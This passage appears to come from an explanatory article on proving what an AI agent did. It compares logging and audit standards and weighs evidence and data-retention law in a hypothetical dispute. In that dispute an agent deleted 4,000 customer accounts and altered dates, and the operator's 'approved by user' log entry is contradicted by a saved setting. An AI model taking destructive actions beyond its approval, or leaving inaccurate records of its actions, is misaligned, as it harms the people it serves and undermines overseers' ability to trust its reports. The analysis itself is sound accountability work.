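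If the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. This presumption of compliance would not make a disputed log entry more believable. ISO/IEC's planned date for the European version of 24970 is 14 June 2027, which would leave providers less than six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

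In the United States, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes a control for non-repudiation. It calls for "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed a specified action. This is a goal for security engineers, and a party could still challenge the evidence in court. NIST's work on agents is less advanced. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper sets no requirements but asks for comments on matters such as tying an agent's actions to a person's authorisation.

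Private standards bind companies through contracts. Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Help Net Security that AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident runtime logging and that insurers are beginning to ask about it. He has an interest in that reading because he plans to launch a witness service. The term "tamper-evident" is also broad enough to cover a hash chain that the operator can rebuild.

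| Text | State | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Adopted; applies from December 2027 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| EN 18229-1 | Earlier draft | Nobody yet; voluntary even when finished |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Adopted | US federal agencies, for the controls that fit each system |
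| NIST's paper on agent identity | Concept for comment | Nobody |
| AIUC-1 | In use | Companies that seek its certificate |
| Sharif's log format | Individual draft | Nobody |

Even a good audit provides little evidence about a single event. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant tests whether a service company's controls worked, usually by checking a sample. If the accountant checked 25 deletions and found an approval for each, the retailer could be more confident in the operator's approval step, but the sample may not have included the deletion on 1 October.

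### What each party would have to show

If the retailer sued the operator for breach of contract in the US or England, it would have to show that its account is more likely true than not. A criminal court would require stronger proof. The database log establishes the deletion. For the date change, the retailer might rely on the Kubernetes entry for "fix_dates.py" and the database update in the same minute. Even without a shared identifier, that could be enough if no other client was changing the table.

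The operator would rely on the user's approval and would normally have to produce evidence of it. Its entry "approved by user" is admissible in principle, but it is weak because the operator wrote it and the record of a saved setting contradicts it. The database provider would show that the request carried a valid credential and point to contract terms that make customers responsible for their credentials. The retailer could answer that only by finding a fault in the provider's own service.

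A missing log can count against the party that lost it. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic data. If it destroyed data to keep it from the other side, the court may presume the data was unfavourable to the party that destroyed it. But if the operator's traces expired on their usual 30-day schedule before anyone could foresee a dispute, the retailer probably wouldn't benefit from this presumption. The retailer should therefore send a written demand to preserve the logs as soon as it notices its loss.

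The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, however, lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and the AI Act's six-month minimum does not permit it to keep full payloads indefinitely. The operator probably handles the customer table on the retailer's behalf. If so, it must delete or return the personal data when the contract ends, including any in its logs, unless the law requires it to keep them. A retailer that cancels the contract could therefore cause its own evidence to be deleted, so it should ask for the data back first.

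Customers can also demand erasure, and the operator might comply by destroying an entry's key. The regulation exempts data that a company needs to bring or defend a legal claim. The operator could rely on this exemption to keep the entries for the 4,000 deleted accounts, but could hardly use it to keep every customer's records in case someone sues.
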